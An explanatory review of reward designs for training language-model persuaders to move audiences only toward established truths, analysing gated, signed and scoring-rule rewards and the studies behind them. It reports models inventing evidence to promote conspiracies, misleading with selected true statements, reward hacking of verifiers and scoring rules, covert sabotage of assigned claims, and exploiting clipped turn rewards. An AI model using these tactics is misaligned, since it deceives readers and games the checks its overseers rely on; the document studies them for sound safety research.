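# Training language models to persuade only toward established facts

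## What the training scheme is and the problem it answers

Persuasion training adjusts a language model, a program that writes text, so that its messages are more likely to change readers' minds. Training a model to persuade only toward established facts means rewarding it only when readers' beliefs move toward something that independent evidence has already settled as true. The idea combines research on how far AI systems can shift people's beliefs with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Researchers have tested the parts separately, but no published experiment appears to have combined them all. The case for combining them rests mainly on recent studies of whether true claims are easier to argue for than false ones.

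### One training episode

A person sits in a canoe floating in a swimming pool, with a rock on board. If they lower the rock into the pool, does the water level rise or fall? It falls. In the canoe, the rock pushes aside its own weight in water. On the bottom of the pool, it pushes aside only its own volume, which is less because rock is denser than water. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tried out their questions on 90 undergraduates. Only 19% answered this one correctly.

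The claim for the episode is that moving the rock into the pool lowers the water level. Its truth label is "true", and nobody in the conversation can influence that label. The model in training is the persuader. The audience is whoever reads the persuader's messages and reports a belief. During training, this is usually a second language model, called a simulated audience, because thousands of conversations with paid participants would be slow and expensive.

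The episode begins with the audience giving a probability for the claim, say 20%. The persuader writes a message, the audience replies, and they continue for a few turns. The audience then gives its probability again, this time 70%. The belief shift is the later number minus the earlier one, or 50 points. Under a gated reward, the simplest version of the scheme, the persuader receives those 50 points because the claim is labeled true. If the persuader had instead argued for the false claim that the water rises, and had moved the audience 50 points toward it, it would have received nothing. (Other formulas subtract points for such movement, or score the accuracy of the audience's final belief.) Ungated persuasion training doesn't use the label, so it gives both conversations the same reward.

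In the last step, reinforcement learning slightly changes the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how probable each next word is. The change makes messages that received a higher reward than expected more probable. Group relative policy optimisation, a widely used method, calculates the expected reward by running the same episode several times and averaging the results. If four attempts at the canoe claim shift belief by 50, 30, 10 and −10 points, the average is 20. The best attempt is 30 points above the average, so the update makes its words more likely, while the worst is 30 points below, so its words become less likely. The full method also rescales these differences and limits how far a single update can go. The persuader isn't told which sentence worked, so the update makes whatever approach the best attempt used more common, whether that was explaining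 displacement clearly or flattering the audience.

Papers in the field use a standard vocabulary. Zeng et al. (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, call the persuader the "agent" and the conversation so far the "state", to which they can add a running estimate of the listener's personality. The "action" is a choice among 27 persuasive strategies, such as an appeal to logic or to credibility, and a conversation lasts ten turns. In other set-ups, the action is just the text. A single score at the end of a conversation makes it hard to tell which messages were persuasive, so Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, track the simulated listener's belief and reward moves throughout the conversation.

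Training a persuader against a simulated audience works, at least without the truth label. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with 3 billion weights to persuade a Llama model with 8 billion weights, which played the audience. The smaller model became considerably more persuasive, though still less so than the most capable models of the time. It also became more persuasive to audiences from two other model families that were not used in training.

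### Whether truth has an advantage of its own

Someone has to supply truth labels and get them right. The labels would matter much less if true claims were easier to argue for. A persuader in ungated training would then succeed mostly when arguing for true claims, and the audience, rather than the labels, would filter out false ones. This depends on the truth advantage, which is how much more a persuader moves an audience when arguing for true claims than for false ones.

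There are decent reasons to expect true claims to have an advantage in persuasion. They have more real evidence behind them, and false positions tend to run into contradictions when somebody asks questions. But a reader in the middle of a conversation can check very little of what the model writes. For example, the model can argue plausibly for the wrong answer to the canoe puzzle by saying that the water must rise because the rock now takes up room in it.

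How much this matters depends on how persuasive the models are, and they are very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI systems against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, on policy questions that the debaters had chosen and researched. The AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. The advantage disappeared when the researchers held an AI system to human typing speed and message length, which suggests that it came from the amount of information per conversation, a mechanism that doesn't obviously favour true claims over false ones.

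Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75, so that belief could move either way. They randomly assigned each participant to talk to a model arguing either for or against the theory, and participants then rated their belief again. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In the other, shown in the third row below, they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows average changes in belief, in points.

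| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, standard, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the models were allowed to lie, arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive. The two columns do not differ reliably for GPT-4o, and which one shows the larger effect varies among the newer models. Participants were not much help as judges either, since they rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it in the GPT-4o experiments where the model could lie.

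Some of the results favor the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. A follow-up conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level. Costello and colleagues also asked people to draft a social media post before and after the conversation. Conversations that argued against a theory had a large effect on what people were willing to share, while those that argued for it had little. A reward based on belief shift would not measure this difference in sharing.

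The third row is the closest thing in these experiments to a truth condition. The instruction cut the model's power to promote conspiracies by roughly two-thirds and left its power to debunk them about where it was. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model did not do as told: in 14.8% of the cases where it was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to, often because it began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing the other way. In the conversations where it did try, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect. The share of its supporting claims that were plainly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, so it was mostly misleading people with true statements, picked and arranged to suggest a false conclusion. (The researchers label this experiment exploratory, and its comparison with the earlier ones runs across separately recruited samples.)

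GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, had the same permission to invent evidence as the others, yet it tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims in these conversations were false, against 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and over 80% for Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. So a commercially available model can strongly favour the truth. The experiment cannot show what in OpenAI's training produced this, and there is no reason to think it was a reward for moving an audience toward facts.

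Calling a conspiracy theory false is sometimes a judgement about the weight of evidence. The canoe puzzle comes from a set of experiments that avoids this problem. Jones and colleagues wrote 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with a definite right answer. Participants answered them and stated their confidence, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The researchers assigned the adviser an answer to argue for. Over the first four conversations, some advisers were always right, some always wrong and some right half the time. The fifth conversation was the test, and in it the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

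Arguing for the right answer gave the adviser little advantage when people were unsure of their own. In the first experiment, the adviser won people over in 76% of the test conversations when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one, a gap well within chance. The researchers pooled the conversations in which the adviser's track record could not distort the comparison. They estimate that arguing for the right answer raised the success rate by about 1 percentage point for someone 50% confident in their first answer and about 17 points for someone 90% confident. The figures are 5 and 14 points when measured as change in confidence, which is closer to what a belief-shift reward would be based on. Almost all of the advantage came from people who were confident in a right answer and kept it. The advantage also depended on a real conversation, since wrong hints did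 as well as right ones when a one-line hint naming an answer replaced the adviser.

Participants learned to rely less on a bad adviser only when they were told the correct answer after each conversation. In the third experiment, the test question was one they had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. They still gave in 48% of the time to an adviser that had been wrong in every conversation, and 38% of the time to one that had been right in every conversation until then, which was not a significant difference. In the second experiment, where participants felt unsure about the test question, the consistently wrong adviser persuaded them 89% of the time.

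This evidence for a truth advantage is weakened by the fact that the model would nearly always have given the right answer if simply asked. Perhaps models argue better for what they would have said anyway, in which case the advantage would vanish on questions they get wrong. The results for human advisers in the fourth experiment are somewhat reassuring. The advisers showed a clear truth advantage, 65% against 33%, and they did no worse at arguing for a true answer when they had first got the question wrong themselves. GPT-5's advantage in the same experiment was smaller, 78% against 63%, and fell just short of statistical significance.

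Other studies fit this picture, with some qualifications. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader steered them toward either a correct or an incorrect answer. People chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer 88.6% of the time when it was correct and 45.7% when it was incorrect. This gap partly reflects what people already knew, because the study counted final answers rather than changes in belief. Anyone who already knew the right answer counts as a success for the truthful persuader and a failure for the deceptive one. By contrast, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an experiment with 1,199 participants, found that deceptive explanations changed people's belief in both true and false news headlines more than honest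 ones did, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

An audience that already knows a good deal gives a persuader some incentive to argue for the truth, but an audience that knows little gives almost none, even though a persuader would be most useful to it. Among the 81% who got the canoe question wrong, or anyone who was merely guessing, a large belief shift is very weak evidence that the persuader was right. If the reward is to favour true claims, it has to use information about which claims are true from a source other than the audience's reaction.

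### Accuracy when persuasiveness goes up

The missing truth advantage is a more serious problem because making models more persuasive also tends to make them less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found this in a study of nearly 77,000 British adults, who each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement with a policy position before and after. The researchers varied the models' size, instructions and training, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

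The most effective instruction told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. It was 27% more persuasive than simply asking the model to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. That version was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had changed the training between the two versions and did not disclose why.

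The researchers also trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the persuader wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one predicted to persuade most. On open-source models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion to a baseline of 7.3 points, the figure Hackenburg and colleagues give in the *Science* version of the paper. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. This was not reinforcement learning, because the persuader's weights never changed. But it selected for what ungated training would reward, and accuracy fell even under this mild pressure. A different method, training the models to imitate about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations, raised accuracy by 4.9 points and had no detectable effect on persuasion.

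The models probably did not become more persuasive by lying. When the researchers explicitly told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Across all conditions, persuasiveness was associated with the number of checkable claims, whether or not they were accurate. A model pushed to supply more facts may run out of accurate ones. If so, errors are a side effect of making more claims, and a persuader could in principle avoid them and remain almost as persuasive.

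These experiments dealt with policy opinions, which have no truth label, so "accuracy" here refers only to the supporting claims. A gated reward instead checks whether the conclusion is true, but not the claims used to support it, so a persuader could earn the full 50 points on the canoe by citing an experiment that nobody ran.

### Willingness and skill

Suppose someone trains a persuader with a gated reward, and it then moves audiences much further toward true claims than toward false ones. That result could mean several things, with very different implications for safety.

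The model may have become less willing to argue for falsehoods. When told to argue that the water rises, it might refuse, argue that the water falls, or give up as soon as the audience objects. GPT-5.2's record on conspiracy theories is an example. Willingness also affects ordinary measurements of the truth advantage. The AI advisers in the canoe study openly abandoned 8% of the false positions they had to defend and only one of 1,467 true ones. When Jones and colleagues excluded the conversations in which the adviser gave way, the overall truth advantage shrank slightly and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But a model's unwillingness can be quite easy to remove. The GPT-4o variant in the first conspiracy experiment, which had extra training to remove its refusals, tried to promote the theory 97% of the time, though the standard version did so just as often.

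The model may also have become better at arguing for truths, for example by explaining displacement in a way that more people can follow. The gated reward directly reinforces this improvement, which is the scheme's only benefit to people who start out with a false belief.

The effect of training on the model's skill at arguing for falsehoods is much harder to predict. A gated reward never rewards that skill directly, so it might decline from lack of use. But it might also grow, because much of what makes an explanation of the canoe effective, such as anticipating the obvious objection or supplying a lot of relevant detail quickly, would work equally well for the wrong answer. The experiments with accurate-arguments-only instructions cannot settle this. Costello and colleagues used the same GPT-4o in their second and third experiments and changed only the instructions, so the weaker effect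 in the third reflects how the model behaved under a particular prompt. The model could still mislead people if given the earlier prompt. To find out what training has done to that ability, an experimenter would have to tell the trained persuader to argue that the water rises, check that it was really trying, and measure how far the audience's beliefs moved.

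## How movement toward the truth is turned into a reward

Every version of the reward uses the same three numbers. The audience assigns the claim a probability of b0 before the conversation and bT after it. The truth label y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. In the canoe episode, b0 was 0.2, bT was 0.7 and y was 1.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Gated | y × (bT − b0) |
| Signed | (2y − 1) × (bT − b0) |
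| Scoring-rule | S(bT, y) − S(b0, y) |

The factor 2y − 1 equals +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, so the signed reward penalizes movement toward false claims, which the gated reward ignores. The scoring-rule reward is the improvement in the audience's score over the conversation, where the formula S scores a probability once the right answer is known. The Brier score is minus the squared distance between the probability and the label, −(b − y)². The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the audience gave to the right answer, which is ln b for a true claim and ln(1 − b) for a false one. Both scores have a maximum of 0, reached only when the audience is certain of the right answer.

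| Claim | Audience moves | Gated | Signed | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.3 to 0.7 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.85 |
| True | 0.7 to 0.9 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.08 | +0.25 |
| False | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.85 |
| False | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.32 | −1.10 |

The signed and Brier columns agree on the moves from 0.3 to 0.7 only because 0.3 and 0.7 are equally far from 0.5. The Brier reward expands to (bT − b0) × (2y − b0 − bT), which is the belief shift times a weight that depends on where on the scale the shift happened. For a shift of a given size, the reward for moving toward the truth is smaller when the audience is already close to it, and the penalty for moving toward a falsehood is larger when the audience is already inclined to believe it. Moving someone from 0.7 to 0.9 gains 0.08 if the claim is true and loses 0.32 if it is false, so the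 expected reward is positive only if the persuader assigns the claim a probability above 80%.

The logarithmic version has no lower limit. Moving an audience's belief in a false claim from 0.5 to 0.999 earns the persuader a penalty of about 6.2, more than seven times the size of the reward in the first row of the table. A few such conversations, or a few wrong labels, could therefore dominate a training run unless the trainer caps the penalty.

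### What an unsure persuader learns

Suppose the persuader does not see the label and thinks the claim is true with probability p. For a language model, p can be the share of true claims among those it cannot tell apart, even if the model never calculates it. The model has to treat those claims alike, and training favours the treatment that gets the highest average reward. The results below follow algebraically from the three reward formulas. No published experiment appears to have compared the three rewards on a trained persuader.

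Under the gated reward, the average reward is p × (bT − b0), which grows with bT whenever p is above zero. A persuader that gives a claim a 1% chance of being true still has an expected reward of 0.0069 for moving the audience's belief from 0.3 to 0.99, and it loses nothing if the claim is false. It should therefore push every claim as hard as it can, so the audience can't use how hard it pushes to judge whether a claim is true.

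The signed reward averages p × (bT − b0) − (1 − p) × (bT − b0), which simplifies to (2p − 1) × (bT − b0). Arguing for the claim now raises the average reward only if p is above one half. But because the average is linear in bT, a persuader that is 51% sure should argue until the audience is certain, exactly as one that is 99% sure should. Below one half, the persuader should argue against the claim until the audience gives it no chance of being true.

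*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to exams. If wrong answers lose no points, a test-taker should always guess. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, guessing raises the expected score only when the test-taker is more than 50% confident. If it loses nine times as many, that threshold rises to 90%. A trainer could likewise make the penalty for moving a listener toward a falsehood nine times the reward for moving them equally far toward the truth. The persuader would then push only when it was more than 90% sure, but it would still push the listener all the way to certainty.

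The average Brier reward is highest when the audience's final belief, bT, equals the persuader's own probability for the claim, p. Leaving out the part that depends only on b0, the average is −p(1 − bT)² − (1 − p)bT². Its slope with respect to bT is 2(p − bT), which is positive while bT is below p and negative once it is above. The persuader therefore does best by leaving the audience exactly as confident as the persuader is. The logarithmic score peaks at the same place, since its slope, p/bT − (1 − p)/(1 − bT), is also zero at bT = p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Here are the average rewards for a persuader that is 60% sure of a claim and an audience that starts at 0.3.

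| Audience ends at | Gated | Signed | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (no change) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | +0.18 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| 0.9 | +0.36 | +0.12 | 0 |
| 1.0 | +0.42 | +0.14 | −0.07 |

Proper scoring rules can reward a model for deliberately answering wrongly when it can choose what it gets graded on. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer a question and state their confidence in the answer. If the reward is only the negative Brier score, a model with an even chance of being right averages −0.25 by giving its best answer and stating 50% confidence. It can get the maximum reward, 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues found that models learn to do this on some questions in practical datasets. Adding one point for every correct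 answer removes the incentive, because the best average reward becomes p², which rises with p, the chance of being right.

A persuader could use the same trick if it chose its own claims and the trainer rewarded only the final grade, S(bT, y). It would pick an absurd claim that everyone already rejects and get the full reward. Subtracting the starting grade, S(b0, y), prevents this because an audience that already rejects the claim has no room to improve. Fixing the claim before the conversation starts also prevents it.

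### Assigned sides and chosen sides

The formulas don't specify who chooses the side the persuader argues for. In persuasion experiments, the experimenter usually does. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), for example, describes paying human persuaders $1 for every 20 points they moved their partner in an assigned direction, up to $5. Adding a gate would mean paying only the persuaders whose assigned side was true. The others would earn nothing however they behaved, and a model trained under the same rule would likewise get no reward whenever it was assigned a false side.

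Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each attempt's reward with its group's average. The version in *SCOPE-RL* (2026) then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The result is the attempt's "advantage". If all the rewards are equal, the advantages are zero by convention. Suppose the trainer assigns the false claim that the canoe puzzle's water level rises, and four attempts move the audience toward that claim by 50, 30, 10 and −10 points. The table gives the advantages before division by the standard deviation.

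| Shift toward "rises" | Gated reward | Gated advantage | Signed reward | Signed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| +0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| +0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

When the assigned claim is false, the gated reward gives every attempt zero, from the most misleading to the one that backfired, so the reward does not change the model's weights. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) names this failure and warns that the usual training charts look normal while it happens. *ExTra* (2026) proves that only an optional penalty for drifting from the original model can still change the weights. A trainer could therefore run thousands of false claims through a gated reward without teaching the persuader any restraint, while the true claims in the same run still trained it to argue better.

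The signed reward does produce an update, but it most strongly reinforces the attempt that pushed the audience away from the assigned claim, so the persuader learns to argue its assigned falsehoods badly. An open refusal that moves nobody earns 0, which is more than the three persuasive attempts earn but less than an argument so weak that the audience concludes the opposite. A trainer who wants honest refusals instead of covert sabotage would have to reward refusing separately.

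This lesson also depends on the persuader recognising which assigned claims are false. If it can't, p is just the share of true claims in the training set. Under the signed reward, pushing then earns nothing on average if half the claims are true, but if 80% are true, the persuader does best by pushing every claim it is assigned.

The persuader can instead choose which answer to argue for. The trainer asks whether the water rises or falls, and the reward depends on which answer the persuader picks. Two of the four attempts argue for the correct answer, that the water falls.

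| Argues that the water | Shift toward its answer | Gated reward | Gated advantage | Signed reward | Signed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls | 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.25 | +0.4 | +0.45 |
| falls | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.05 | +0.2 | +0.25 |
| rises | 0.5 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| rises | 0.3 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.3 | −0.25 |

The attempt that argued most persuasively was wrong, and it loses under both rewards. The zero that carried no information when every attempt earned it now counts against the false side, because another attempt at the same question earned something. (OpenAI has tried a correctness-gated reward when training a persuader together with its checker, and LACIE, a method for training speakers on listeners' reactions, ranks outcomes by whether the listener accepts or rejects a right or wrong answer.)

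Letting the persuader choose its answer also causes problems. If all four attempts argue that the water rises, the gated rewards are all zero again, so the persuader gets no correction on the questions it always gets wrong. Those errors may also be unusually convincing. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer to a weaker judge. Judges were less accurate when the model argued for a wrong answer it had picked itself than when it argued for a wrong answer the experimenters had assigned. This is consistent with the finding stated in the title of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). More recent work has still moved toward choice. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, describes a set-up in which each model argues for its own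 position from the start.

The gated reward can also favor arguing for the side the persuader thinks is less likely. Suppose the persuader is 60% sure that the water falls and the audience is 80% sure. Arguing that it falls can move the audience by at most 20 points, for an average reward of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Arguing that it rises can move the audience by up to 80 points, for an average of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. In general, if the persuader can make the audience certain of either side, it gets a higher average reward by arguing against whichever side the audience believes more strongly than the persuader does. In this example, the persuader would do best under the signed reward by arguing that the water falls, and under the Brier reward by lowering the audience's confidence from 80% to 60%.

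### How comparing attempts can undo the scoring rule

All the attempts in a group concern the same claim, so they share a label. On a true claim, the gated, signed and scoring-rule rewards all rank the attempts by how convinced they left the audience, from most to least. If the attempts also start from the same audience, b0 is the same for all of them and cancels when the group's average is subtracted, as Liu and colleagues point out for their own reward. So no single group trains a persuader to stop at p. The stopping point comes from the balance between groups, which dividing by the standard deviation can destroy.

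Suppose a persuader cannot tell 100 claims apart, and 80 of them are true. It can argue in a measured style that leaves the audience at 0.8 or an emphatic style that leaves it at 0.95. The emphatic style's Brier score is 0.0375 better on each true claim and 0.2625 worse on each false one. Over the whole set it gains 3 points and loses 5.25, so the measured style wins, as it should when the probability of truth is 0.8. But if each group contains two attempts in each style, dividing by the standard deviation gives the emphatic attempts an advantage of exactly +1 in the 80 true groups and −1 in the 20 false ones, and the emphatic style wins comfortably. The division removes the sizes of the gains and losses and keeps only their direction. This makes the Brier reward much like the signed one, which pushes the audience toward certainty whenever the probability of truth is above one half.

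The remedy is to subtract the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues do this for the part of their reward that tracks the listener's belief, though their reason is different: they want a single setting to control how much that part counts. Anyone who reports using a proper scoring rule with GRPO should also report whether they kept the division, because the reward formula alone does not determine the persuader's incentives.

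### Paying turn by turn

A persuasive conversation can go badly in the middle. Suppose that over three turns the audience's belief in a true claim goes from 0.3 to 0.5, slips to 0.4 after a confusing remark, and ends at 0.7. The Brier rewards for the turns are +0.24, −0.11 and +0.27, and they add up to 0.40, the same as for a direct move from 0.3 to 0.7. This happens because each turn's reward is the new grade minus the old one, so the intermediate grades cancel:

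[S(b1, y) − S(b0, y)] + [S(b2, y) − S(b1, y)] + … + [S(bT, y) − S(bT−1, y)] = S(bT, y) − S(b0, y)

The gated and signed rewards add up in the same way. A trainer can therefore show the persuader which remark did harm without changing the total reward available. The persuader also can't earn extra by prolonging the conversation or by moving the audience away from the truth and back again.

The best-tested example of rewarding each turn for moving probability toward a correct answer is ΔBelief-RL, which Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) used in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* to train models to play Twenty Questions. The model in training asks yes-or-no questions about a secret word, and a second model, which knows the word, answers them. After each answer, the researchers measure the probability that the questioner itself assigns to the secret word. The turn's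 reward includes the logarithm of that probability minus its logarithm one turn earlier, which is the logarithmic scoring-rule reward for a claim that is always true. They added this to a reward for winning and to penalties for long games, repeated questions and badly formatted ones. They then compared each question with those asked at the same turn in the other 15 games in its group.

The larger questioner, with 4 billion weights, found the word in 13% of games before reinforcement learning, 24% after training that scored only whole games, and about 34% after ΔBelief-RL. DeepSeek-V3.2, a general-purpose model with more than 100 times as many weights, found it in 14%. The questioner trained with ΔBelief-RL did about as well when other models answered its questions. It also beat the one trained on whole games at tasks it had not trained on, such as solving murder mysteries and diagnosing customers'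 problems.

Auzina and colleagues give zero reward when belief falls, because negative rewards made training unstable, but copying this for a persuader would be risky. With falls clipped to zero, the rewards from each turn no longer add up to the net change. If belief drops from 0.5 to 0.25 and then recovers, the full formula gives a total reward of zero, while the clipped one gives ln 2, or about 0.69. A questioner has little opportunity to exploit this because it doesn't write the answers, but a persuader writes the messages that move its audience, so it could earn reward by confusing people and then correcting them. The researchers got the best results with a weight of 0.1 on the belief term, and training collapsed at 0.5 or higher.

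ΔBelief-RL supports only part of the case for training persuaders this way. It shows that a turn-by-turn reward for probability placed on the right answer is a usable training signal, and *A²TGPO* (2026) uses a similar one for models that answer questions with the help of tools. But the questioner in ΔBelief-RL persuades nobody. It learns from another model's mostly reliable answers, and no reward concerns a falsehood. Liu and colleagues did train a persuader, rewarding it for each turn's change in a simulated listener's attitude, but they used no truth label. Their reward raised the share of conversations ending in full acceptance to 52.5%, compared with 35.8% for the best version without it.

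### The origin in prediction markets

The idea of rewarding an improvement in a score comes from economics. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) addresses how to combine many forecasters' opinions into a single probability. An ordinary scoring rule gets an honest estimate from each forecaster but doesn't combine the estimates, while an ordinary betting market produces one number but needs several people willing to bet on the same event. A market scoring rule keeps one current probability that anyone may change. Once the outcome is known, each person receives the score of the probability they set minus the score of the one they replaced.

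Suppose the market starts at 0.3, three traders move it in turn to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, and the event then happens. With the logarithmic score, the first trader receives 0.69, the second pays 0.18 and the third receives 0.47. These sum to 0.98, which is what a single trader would have earned for moving the market straight from 0.3 to 0.8. The organiser's total payment depends only on the first and last probabilities, however many people trade. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the advantage as not paying for the same information twice. A trader who agrees with the current probability can leave it alone and receive nothing, while one who disagrees expects to profit by changing it to what they believe.

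The training scheme uses the same formula as the market, but replaces the market's probability with the audience's belief and the trader with the persuader. A trader who believes the probability is 0.6 can set the market to 0.6 directly, whereas a persuader with the same belief has to find words that bring its particular audience to 0.6, and the words that work best may not be the ones that explain the most.

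Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, had already proposed a market-like scheme for training language models. One model predicts what a human will think about a question at the end of the procedure, while another writes text meant to change that conclusion as much as possible. As *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) explains, the first model should predict what the human would believe after seeing all possible arguments. The second model is rewarded for movement in any direction, without a truth label, so the scheme favors the truth only if the human would reach it after seeing all those arguments. In short conversations, the truth has only a small and unreliable advantage, which is a reason to want a label, although it doesn't show what people would believe after hearing every argument.

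### Audiences that already agree, and evidence that falls short

When an audience already gives a true claim a 97% probability, the persuader can gain at most 0.03 under the gated and signed rewards and 0.0009 under the Brier reward. Lowering the audience's estimate to 50% would lose it 0.47 and about 0.25, respectively. The small gain is sensible, since the audience needs no help, but dividing by the standard deviation causes trouble here too. Under the gated reward, four attempts that leave the audience at 97, 97.5, 98 and 98.5% get exactly the same advantages as four that shift it by −10, 10, 30 and 50 points. Random variation in an audience's reports can therefore shape the persuader as strongly as a real change of mind. A trainer can avoid most of this by leaving out claims that the audience already accepts.

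Overshooting is harder to prevent, because proper scoring keeps a persuader from overstating its confidence only when it is itself unsure. The Brier reward is highest on average when the audience ends up as confident as the persuader, which may be far more confident than its arguments justify. For example, a persuader may know from its earlier training that a claim is true but be able to offer only enough evidence in the conversation to justify 70% confidence. Its probability p is close to 1, so the reward favours making the audience certain by any means that works, including sounding authoritative.

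The alternative is to score the audience's beliefs against the evidence. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, did something similar for models that gather evidence on their own. In one task, an object is hidden under one of four cups, and the model has lifted two of them without finding it. A reward based on the outcome would be as high for a lucky guess as for a justified answer. The simulator instead calculates the exact probability of each possibility given what the model has seen, which is 50% for each remaining cup, and penalises a guess by about 7 points whether or not it is right. Lifting another cup carries almost no penalty. After training, models answered with sufficient evidence in 51%, 12% and 74% of episodes on three benchmarks, up from 8%, 0.4% and 36%.

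Applying this to persuasion would mean replacing y in the Brier formula with q, the probability that the evidence in the conversation supports. If q is 0.7 and the audience starts at 0.3, raising its belief to 0.7 earns 0.16, while raising it to 1 earns only 0.07. With the ordinary label for a true claim, these outcomes earn 0.40 and 0.49. Sin and colleagues can calculate q because their simulator can list every possibility, but for most claims that people argue about, someone would have to estimate it. A simpler but cruder option is a scoring rule that penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, whereas the Brier score treats them alike. Tan and colleagues construct several such rules and find that models trained with them tend to be cautious in stating their own confidence.

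Silence gives a reward of zero under all three schemes, provided the audience doesn't change its mind unprompted. With the gated reward, a persuader with any chance of moving the audience should never stay silent, because trying to persuade has a positive expected reward whenever p is above zero. With the signed reward, silence is best only at exactly p = 0.5, because at any other p the persuader gains by arguing for or against the claim. Adding the ninefold penalty would make silence best anywhere from p = 0.1 to p = 0.9. With the Brier reward, the highest expected reward is (p − b0)², the square of the persuader's disagreement with the audience, so silence is best when the two already agree. Subtracting a small amount for each conversation makes silence best when they nearly agree, too. If that amount is 0.01, the persuader should stay silent whenever its confidence is within 10 percentage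 points of the audience's.

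## Where the truth labels come from and what their errors do

In the canoe episode, physics determines the label. Suppose the trainer instead labelled the claim true whenever the audience's final belief was above 50%. A persuader that moved the audience from 20% to 70% would then receive 0.5 under both the gated and the signed reward, whichever way the water really goes. The Brier reward would be largest when the persuader made the audience certain of the side it had initially doubted. All three rewards would therefore train ungated persuasion.

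Having a separate judge decide doesn't help if the judge reads the persuader's messages. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifiers, the programs or models that decide whether an answer earns a reward in reinforcement learning. Some language models used as verifiers approved answers that consisted of a single colon. In one training run, the model learned to exploit a weakness of this kind, and 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:". A persuader would be at least as likely to find such words, because it is trained almost entirely to win readers over.

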